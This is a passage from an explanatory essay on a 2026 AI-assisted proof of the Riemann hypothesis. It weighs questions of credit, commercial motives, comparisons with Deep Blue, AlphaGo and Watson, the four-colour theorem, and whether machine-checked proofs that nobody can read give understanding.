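The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed since June, says that credit and responsibility belong to people and not to automated systems. But the mathematician Timothy Gowers pointed out that when an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, it used mathematics that people had developed, yet nobody credits those people with the solution, and he thinks nobody should. Pennock (2026) takes the declaration's side in the review *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research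 agents*, arguing that AI systems can't be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible. He also rejects calling them "scientists", the word that King's team used for Adam.

Both positions can be right if discovering a result and taking responsibility for it are treated as separate roles. Claude found the argument for the August bound, and it would be false for Sumner to sign as its discoverer. Furman and Alpöge take responsibility for the paper, which Claude can't do. The August paper's credit statement separates the roles in this way, which gives readers more information than a byline would. Hexagon, a new site for mathematics papers, goes further by requiring a person to take responsibility for each paper and to disclose how much of it an AI wrote and how much of it that person understands.

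The companies have a commercial interest in how people describe these results. Customers can buy access to Claude but not to Alpöge's expertise, so "AI solved it" is a better advertisement than "a brilliant mathematician solved it with AI". In August theHigherGeometer passed on a rumour that an AI company was holding back a result about prime numbers until it would have the greatest marketing effect. The rumour isn't evidence that any company did this, but it shows how suspicious people are of these announcements.

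Anthropic had a particular reason to welcome the attention in November because it was about to list its shares on the stock market. The Next Web reported on 18 November, two days before the proof, that critics had published a statement against the company ahead of the listing. Alpöge's note does not mention the shares, and no evidence has emerged that Anthropic chose the date to help sell them.

Marcus wrote that the news came "just after the market closed" and hardly moved the price of Anthropic stock. He was wrong about the time, because Sutherland's computer had finished compiling the proof by 16:43 UTC, when it was still morning in New York and the market had hours left to react. To explain the lack of excitement, Marcus quoted the journalist Jeremy Kahn, who said that solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help a business negotiate a contract or work out its taxes.

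## Do the lessons of chess and Go apply to AI discoveries?

Commentators have compared the AI mathematics of 2026 with both the Deep Blue and AlphaGo matches, and two of them drew opposite lessons from Deep Blue. Tristan Buckmaster called his work with Levent Alpöge a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment, meaning that mathematics had reached a turning point. Marcus compared the Riemann proof with Deep Blue to argue that the proof would change much less than people expected. Kit Yates, a mathematician at the University of Bath, preferred a comparison with AlphaGo's move 37.

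### Another Deep Blue?

Marcus remembers the 1997 match as an amazing feat of brute force, done "in a special-purpose way that didn't generalize" to much else. He adds that many people wrote that it would change the world, and it did not. He doubts that the Riemann proof will generalise either, because Alpöge and Claude depended on Lean and its library Mathlib. Hundreds or perhaps thousands of people built Mathlib, which now has more than two million lines. The library is of little use to a biologist or a business, and formal checking is much harder to arrange outside mathematics.

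The comparison is wrong about the machine, because Deep Blue's chips could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose language model that people also use for programming and correspondence. Models of this kind can also solve many sorts of mathematical problem. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes the second round of First Proof, a test that uses solved but unpublished problems. Its organisers gave ten problems from a wide range of fields to four AI systems, which used models publicly available in May 2026. Expert referees passed at least one solution to seven of the ten, and the computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

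"Brute force" is also a poor description. Claude tried 650 ideas that failed before it found its August result on the zeta function, whereas Deep Blue examined 650 chess positions in about five millionths of a second.

But Marcus is right about checking. The rules of chess immediately settle whether a program has won, and Lean immediately shows whether a proof is valid. In both cases a program can fail and try again as often as its computers allow, without waiting for a person to judge each attempt. By contrast, the chemists who disputed the A-Lab's new materials needed months to establish what the robots had made.

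Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned for decades that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, also thinks checking is what matters, but he reaches the opposite conclusion. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including the work of building better AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has made a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet a weapon but comes from a process that might go further. He also points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign more often than any other problem, so nobody can say it was just a famous problem that happened to suit AI.

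That last argument is good but incomplete. Herbert Simon had also named chess in advance, but the machine that beat the champion had no other abilities. Naming a test beforehand prevents people from choosing a flattering one afterwards, but the test may still measure less than they hoped.

The underlying disagreement between Marcus and Yudkowsky is about how much of the world can be tested easily. Computer programs are an intermediate case. Lean began as a tool for checking them (Cutts, 2026, *AI is turning math into a science*), but it can check a program only against an exact description of what the program should do. Somebody has to write that description, and nobody knows how to write one for a good medical decision. The Riemann proof is therefore strong evidence about what AI can do where checking is easy and exact, and much weaker evidence about what it can do elsewhere.

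### A move 37 for mathematics?

In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) expects people to remember the proof as the event that convinced them AI had become better than them at perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. He compares his own reaction to waking up and finding that a mountain he had always seen from his bedroom window had vanished.

The proof does resemble move 37 in that parts of it surprised an expert. Professionals at first took AlphaGo's move for a mistake because good human players don't usually play that way. Alpöge reports similar surprise at some of Claude's suggestions, including the chain of length √X, which he expected to astonish other mathematicians.

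People could learn from AlphaGo's move more quickly than from the Riemann proof. Every professional watching in Seoul could see the stone and follow its effect on the rest of the game. The Riemann proof contains millions of lines of code, and its new ideas, if it has many, are still hard to find. AlphaGo also chose its move without help, while Alpöge steered Claude for much of the work.

That makes the proof an odd choice of evidence that AI has overtaken mathematicians. It shows that one mathematician and Claude together did what nobody had managed in 167 years. OpenAI's October release supports Yates's claim better, because its model tried about 4,000 problems, far too many for a mathematician to guide it through each.

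The later history of Go suggests how to test his comparison. Professionals improved after free programs showed them which lines an engine had considered, not when DeepMind published AlphaGo's games. If that pattern holds, releasing the Lean code will teach mathematicians little until someone extracts the ideas from it. The proof will deserve the comparison if mathematicians start using its methods on other problems.

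AlphaGo's successors learned to play without human games, but AI has also not yet learned mathematics without relying on human work. Tao points out that mathematical AI is trained on theories that people have built and rebuilt over centuries. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes an "AlphaZero Test" of this dependence, proposed by the mathematician Peter Sarnak. He would give a theorem prover only the elementary statement of the Ramanujan conjecture, with no outside data or theory.

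The conjecture concerns the sum of powers of x obtained by multiplying out the product x(1 − x)²⁴(1 − x²)²⁴(1 − x³)²⁴…. It is that, for every prime p, the number in front of xᵖ is at most 2p^(11/2) in size. When p is 2, that number is −24 and the limit is about 90. Pierre Deligne proved the conjecture in the 1970s using an enormous amount of geometry that others had developed. A program that found a proof from the statement alone would have had to invent some substitute for that geometry.

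### Watson and the promises in medicine

IBM's experience with Watson shows how badly people can extrapolate from a contest. In February 2011, the program beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the greatest champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, over two televised games. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600. For each clue, Watson searched about 200 million pages of stored text for possible answers and scored them by many different methods. It combined the scores to estimate its chance of being right, and tried to answer only if that estimate was high enough.

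Part of Watson's advantage came from the buzzer. Contestants may press it only after the host has finished reading the clue and a staff member has turned on a light. Anyone who presses too early must wait a quarter of a second. Watson received an electronic signal when the light came on and could press the button within about eight milliseconds. People take around two-tenths of a second to react to a light, so Jennings and Rutter had to guess when it would come on.

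IBM argued that a person who anticipated the signal perfectly could beat Watson to the buzzer, because Watson always waited for the signal. That is true, but hardly anyone can time it that precisely, and champions know so many of the answers that the buzzer often decides who scores. Watson still had to understand puns and indirect clues, so its win was a real achievement. But it also made a mistake no American contestant would make. Asked under the heading "U.S. Cities" for a city with one airport named after a hero of the Second World War and another after a battle, Watson answered Toronto instead of Chicago.

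The day after the last episode, IBM announced that it would develop the technology for medicine. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on a Watson system to advise cancer doctors, then shelved it without using it to treat patients. IBM developed another system, Watson for Oncology, with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and sold it to hospitals in several countries.

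In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations by Watson for Oncology. For one invented patient with severe bleeding, the program had suggested a drug that can cause severe bleeding. Doctors had trained it largely on invented cases instead of records of real patients. IBM spent about $4 billion buying health-data companies and in 2022 sold much of the business, reportedly for just over $1 billion.

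Much of the difference between Watson's performance on *Jeopardy!* and in medicine comes from how easily its answers could be checked. Every *Jeopardy!* clue has a short answer that the writers already know, so IBM's engineers could test each change to Watson on thousands of old clues. Cancer treatment has no such set of known answers, and doctors may wait years to find out whether they chose well. In 2018 S. P. Somashekhar and colleagues reported that Watson for Oncology agreed with a panel of doctors at a hospital in Bangalore in 93 per cent of breast cancer cases. This agreement shows that Watson gave conventional advice, but not that patients lived longer.

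DeepMind's move from Go to biology went much better. AlphaFold was a new program, not AlphaGo applied to proteins, and its field already had a good test, CASP. Watson and AlphaFold support Marcus's point that success in a contest carries over best to fields with good tests of their own.

But Watson is a poor guide to Claude in another respect, because in 2011 IBM was promising medical products that did not yet exist, while Anthropic already sells Claude for many kinds of work. A company that wants to know whether Claude can read a contract can test it on some contracts instead of inferring the answer from a theorem about prime numbers.

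### A contest without an opponent

Some writers described the Riemann proof as a defeat, in much the same terms used for the chess and Go matches. Romero (2026) wrote in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that mathematicians were watching "a field die". Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, two philosophers who write about mathematics and AI, had rejected this description in September, after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

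In chess, one player's win is the other's loss, but mathematicians were not playing against Claude, and many of them gained from the result. It strengthened their earlier work, which Deep Blue's win did not do for Kasparov's earlier games. Yates points out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…", and all of those now hold without that condition.

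Anyone can also use a theorem once it is public, as well as the software that checks it. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) gives an unusual example. Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, thought he had proved that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. (In a magic square, every row, column and diagonal has the same sum.) A journal's reviewer declined to look for the error, because claimed proofs of this problem nearly always contain one, and advised him to write the proof in Lean, a proof-checking program.

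Fukui had never used Lean, but he spent months working in it with AI coding agents. The last step forced him to state separately a claim that his manuscript had passed over, and he saw that he had no proof of it. This left the theorem unproved, but he had found the mistake himself, without needing an expert to take him seriously.

The machines that find the proofs are less widely available. Alpöge used a version of Claude that Anthropic had not released, and OpenAI's October papers came from an unreleased model. DeepMind never released AlphaGo either, so Go players had to build their own copy.

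People also decided which questions the machines worked on. AlphaGo could only play Go, but mathematicians can choose different problems. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, consider the suggestion that mathematicians should respond as chess and Go players did and keep playing. They agree that winning is not the only point of a game, citing the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's example of Twister, which nobody plays mainly to win. But they call that response an unnecessary retreat because mathematics is not a game. Mathematicians also invent concepts, connect distant subjects, ask new questions and teach.

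*The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) adds a practical reason against leaving the answers to machines and keeping only the questions for people. People who don't understand a subject cannot tell what they need to ask. If he is right, choosing good questions depends on the understanding that mathematicians have so far gained by looking for answers.

This part of the argument may not last. Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medalist, predicted in July 2026 that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years and would propose conjectures and definitions as well as proofs, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Claude already chose its own question in August, when it gave up on the Riemann hypothesis and turned to the zeros on the critical line.

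### What mathematicians can still lose

Mathematicians have sometimes had opponents too. Fukui recounts that around 1515 Scipione del Ferro discovered how to solve a type of cubic equation and told almost no one, because mathematicians of the time won reputations in public contests. In 1535 Antonio Fior, who had learned the method from him, challenged Niccolò Tartaglia with thirty problems. Tartaglia worked out the method and solved them all, while Fior solved none of the problems he received in return. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz later quarrelled over who had invented calculus. The Royal Society, with Newton as its president, appointed a committee, which ruled in his favour.

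Only one person or team can be first to prove a theorem, so the competition for priority has losers. Buckmaster and Alpöge experienced this when OpenAI heard a rumour of their work and started its own search. The day after OpenAI announced its proof, Willison (2026) quoted Tao's warning that such rumours can now set off a massive AI effort "to flatten" a problem before the original project has reached its potential. Tao feared that mathematicians would stop sharing promising ideas. That would bring back something like del Ferro's secrecy, after centuries in which they had good reasons to publish.

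Tao also thinks AI is using up the supply of good open problems, which people cannot easily replace. A chess player who loses can start another game from the same position, but a doctoral student whose problem an AI system solves has to find a new one, possibly after years of work on the old one.

Careers are at risk too. Many younger mathematicians now wonder whether the profession is still worth entering, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Professional chess has survived, and audiences still watch Magnus Carlsen because they want to see a person play. But an engineer who uses a theorem has no reason to prefer one that a person proved, so mathematicians whose jobs depend mainly on proving theorems are more at risk than chess players were.

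People who explain mathematics may be in a better position. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the Riemann proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Commentators do a similar job in Go, where viewers can see an engine's evaluation but still want someone to explain it.

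### The four-colour theorem

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring regions must have different colours. Mathematicians have disagreed ever since about proofs that nobody can read.

If the four-colour theorem were false, there would be a smallest map that needs five colours. Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand arrangements of regions and showed that such a map must contain at least one of them. They then had to show that each arrangement leads to a contradiction. A single region with three neighbours is a simpler example. Shrinking that region to a point leaves a smaller map, which needs at most four colours. The region can then be put back and given a colour that none of its three neighbours has, so the whole map needs only four colours, which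 contradicts the assumption.

The arrangements on their list were far more complicated, so Appel and Haken used a computer to check them. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) repeats their description of what a reader would face, which included 50 pages of text and diagrams, another 85 pages with almost 2,500 more diagrams, 400 pages of microfiche and about 1,200 hours of computer time.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that this changed the meaning of proof. A mathematician could survey an ordinary proof, checking from beginning to end that each step followed, but nobody could do that here. Anyone who accepted the theorem had to trust that a computer had worked correctly, much as scientists trust an experiment, so mathematics now contained a result that rested partly on empirical evidence.

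Later proofs partly answered this objection. In 1997 Neil Robertson and three colleagues published a simpler proof that still needed a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in the proof assistant Coq, so people no longer had to trust programs written specially for the problem, only Coq's small kernel, which many other proofs had tested.

Tymoczko could still reply that a computer has to run the kernel. But people also make mistakes when they check proofs by hand. Fukui mentions that the referees of Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, were reportedly only 99 per cent certain of it after years of work. The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky discovered years after publication that a key lemma in one of his own papers was wrong. People had trusted him and had not checked the details. A check that anyone can repeat on a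 different machine is better evidence that a proof is correct than a reading by hand.

Tymoczko's point about understanding has held up better than his doubts about the evidence. Gonthier's proof confirmed that four colours are enough but did not make the reason any easier to see. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) notes that fifty years after Appel and Haken's proof, people are still looking for one that explains why the theorem is true.

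### Is the Riemann proof an "empty triumph"?

De Toffoli and Duede distinguish a *logical* proof, a chain of valid steps that a machine can check without understanding, from an *intelligible* proof, which contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, pass on and use. Until recently the two usually came together, because nobody could write a very long logical proof without first having the ideas behind it. AI can now produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible. In their view a real solution needs both, and an answer alone is like the number 42, which a computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* gives as the answer to life, the universe and everything.

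De Toffoli and Duede applied the argument to the Riemann hypothesis in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, an article for the website of the Institute of Art and Ideas. They added that a proof lets people believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since in principle they can check it themselves. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg went further a year earlier, saying that a huge Lean proof of the hypothesis would not count as a proof and that he would not care that it existed.

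The obvious reply is that the proof has settled whether the hypothesis is true. Cutts argues that anyone who trusts Lean to check proofs must accept this one. De Toffoli and Duede concede much of this. In September they called the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes result "a genuine and important contribution" that secures certainty. They also mention the opposite failure, in which William Thurston announced a major theorem in geometry without complete proofs and two other mathematicians complained that the gaps had blocked further work. "Empty triumph" is therefore too strong a title for their argument, because hundreds of theorems that assumed the hypothesis are now proved, even if nobody can yet explain the result.

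It is also unclear whether the Lean proof forces people to rely on someone else's word, since anyone with a large enough computer can run the check. They can't follow the reasoning, though, and *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) argues that correctness alone is not enough to make a proof valuable as knowledge. It accepts the suggestion of Jeremy Avigad, a specialist in formal proof, that some formal proofs may offer a different kind of understanding from the usual one.

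Explanation can come after proof, but it doesn't always. Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, another Millennium problem, in 2002 and 2003 and never submitted it to a journal. Other mathematicians wrote long accounts that filled in his arguments, and the community accepted the proof. Perelman, however, understood his own proof. The four-colour theorem still has no such explanation.

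The Riemann proof may turn out to be more like Perelman's, because it seems to contain ideas and not just a long list of cases. Cutts estimated that reading the original 17 million lines would take more than 13 working years. At the same speed, reading the 76,000 lines of the version released five days later would take about 16 working days, though understanding them could take longer. Fukui describes a 265-page guide to the argument for the zeta function, which assumes 13 statements without proof. AI agents have also written an explanation of the compact version, but no human referee has reviewed it yet.

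The decision on the Riemann prize depends on this dispute. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium prizes, said of it, "We haven't decided" (Forshaw (2026), *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*). The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance". But it also said that the journey to rigorous human understanding would be arduous, and that the principles behind the institute's rules require both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. On that reading, Alpöge has met the requirement of correctness but will need other people's help to meet that of understanding.

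### Tao's proposal to reward digestion

Tao had suggested a response to this problem before the Riemann proof appeared. In an essay based on a July 2026 lecture, he asks what mathematicians want when they solve a problem. The goal "solve as many problems as possible" would reward false proofs, so he adds that someone must verify the solutions. A verified proof may still be unreadable, so he adds that it must be clearly explained. Other mathematicians then have to absorb the result and use it, and eventually they should work it into the standard theory of the subject. Tao calls this last stage the slowest and most valuable.

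Tao argues that for most of history, one of these goals could stand in for the others, because anyone who solved a hard problem usually had to develop new methods and then taught them to students. AI breaks this connection because it can produce proofs without achieving the other goals. Tao cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Journals, prizes and hiring committees developed when proofs were scarce, and they may work badly now that proofs are plentiful.

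He therefore proposes giving less credit for being first and more for digestion, the work that follows a verified proof. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that mathematicians should regard a proof nobody can explain as incomplete even if a computer has verified it.

By that standard the Riemann proof is incomplete, since Alpöge says he has not mastered the mathematics around it. Applied strictly, the standard would also have kept the proof private, which Persiflage argued against. It makes more sense for journals and prizes than for releasing code, and the Clay Institute is applying a similar standard to the Riemann proof.

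In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, argues that outsiders will go on believing that machines make mathematicians obsolete as long as mathematicians mainly reward one another for proofs. He wants universities to give academic credit for new and compelling "motivated explanations", much as they have for proofs of open problems.

AI companies have less reason to change. On 5 September, three days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Tao (2026) proposed on Mastodon that the companies compete to be first with a new mathematical insight instead of a solution. That contest would be better but much harder to judge. Lean can certify a proof within a day, while mathematicians may need years to decide whether an idea was important. A company that wants publicity will prefer the result it can announce now.

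People would still need to digest AI discoveries even if AI systems wrote better explanations. Tao warns that a proof can be too polished. When people write proofs, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma often shows readers where the difficulty lies, and an AI system may remove such signs. As a young man, he struggled hard with the mathematician Jean Bourgain's papers, and he says this taught him how Bourgain thought.
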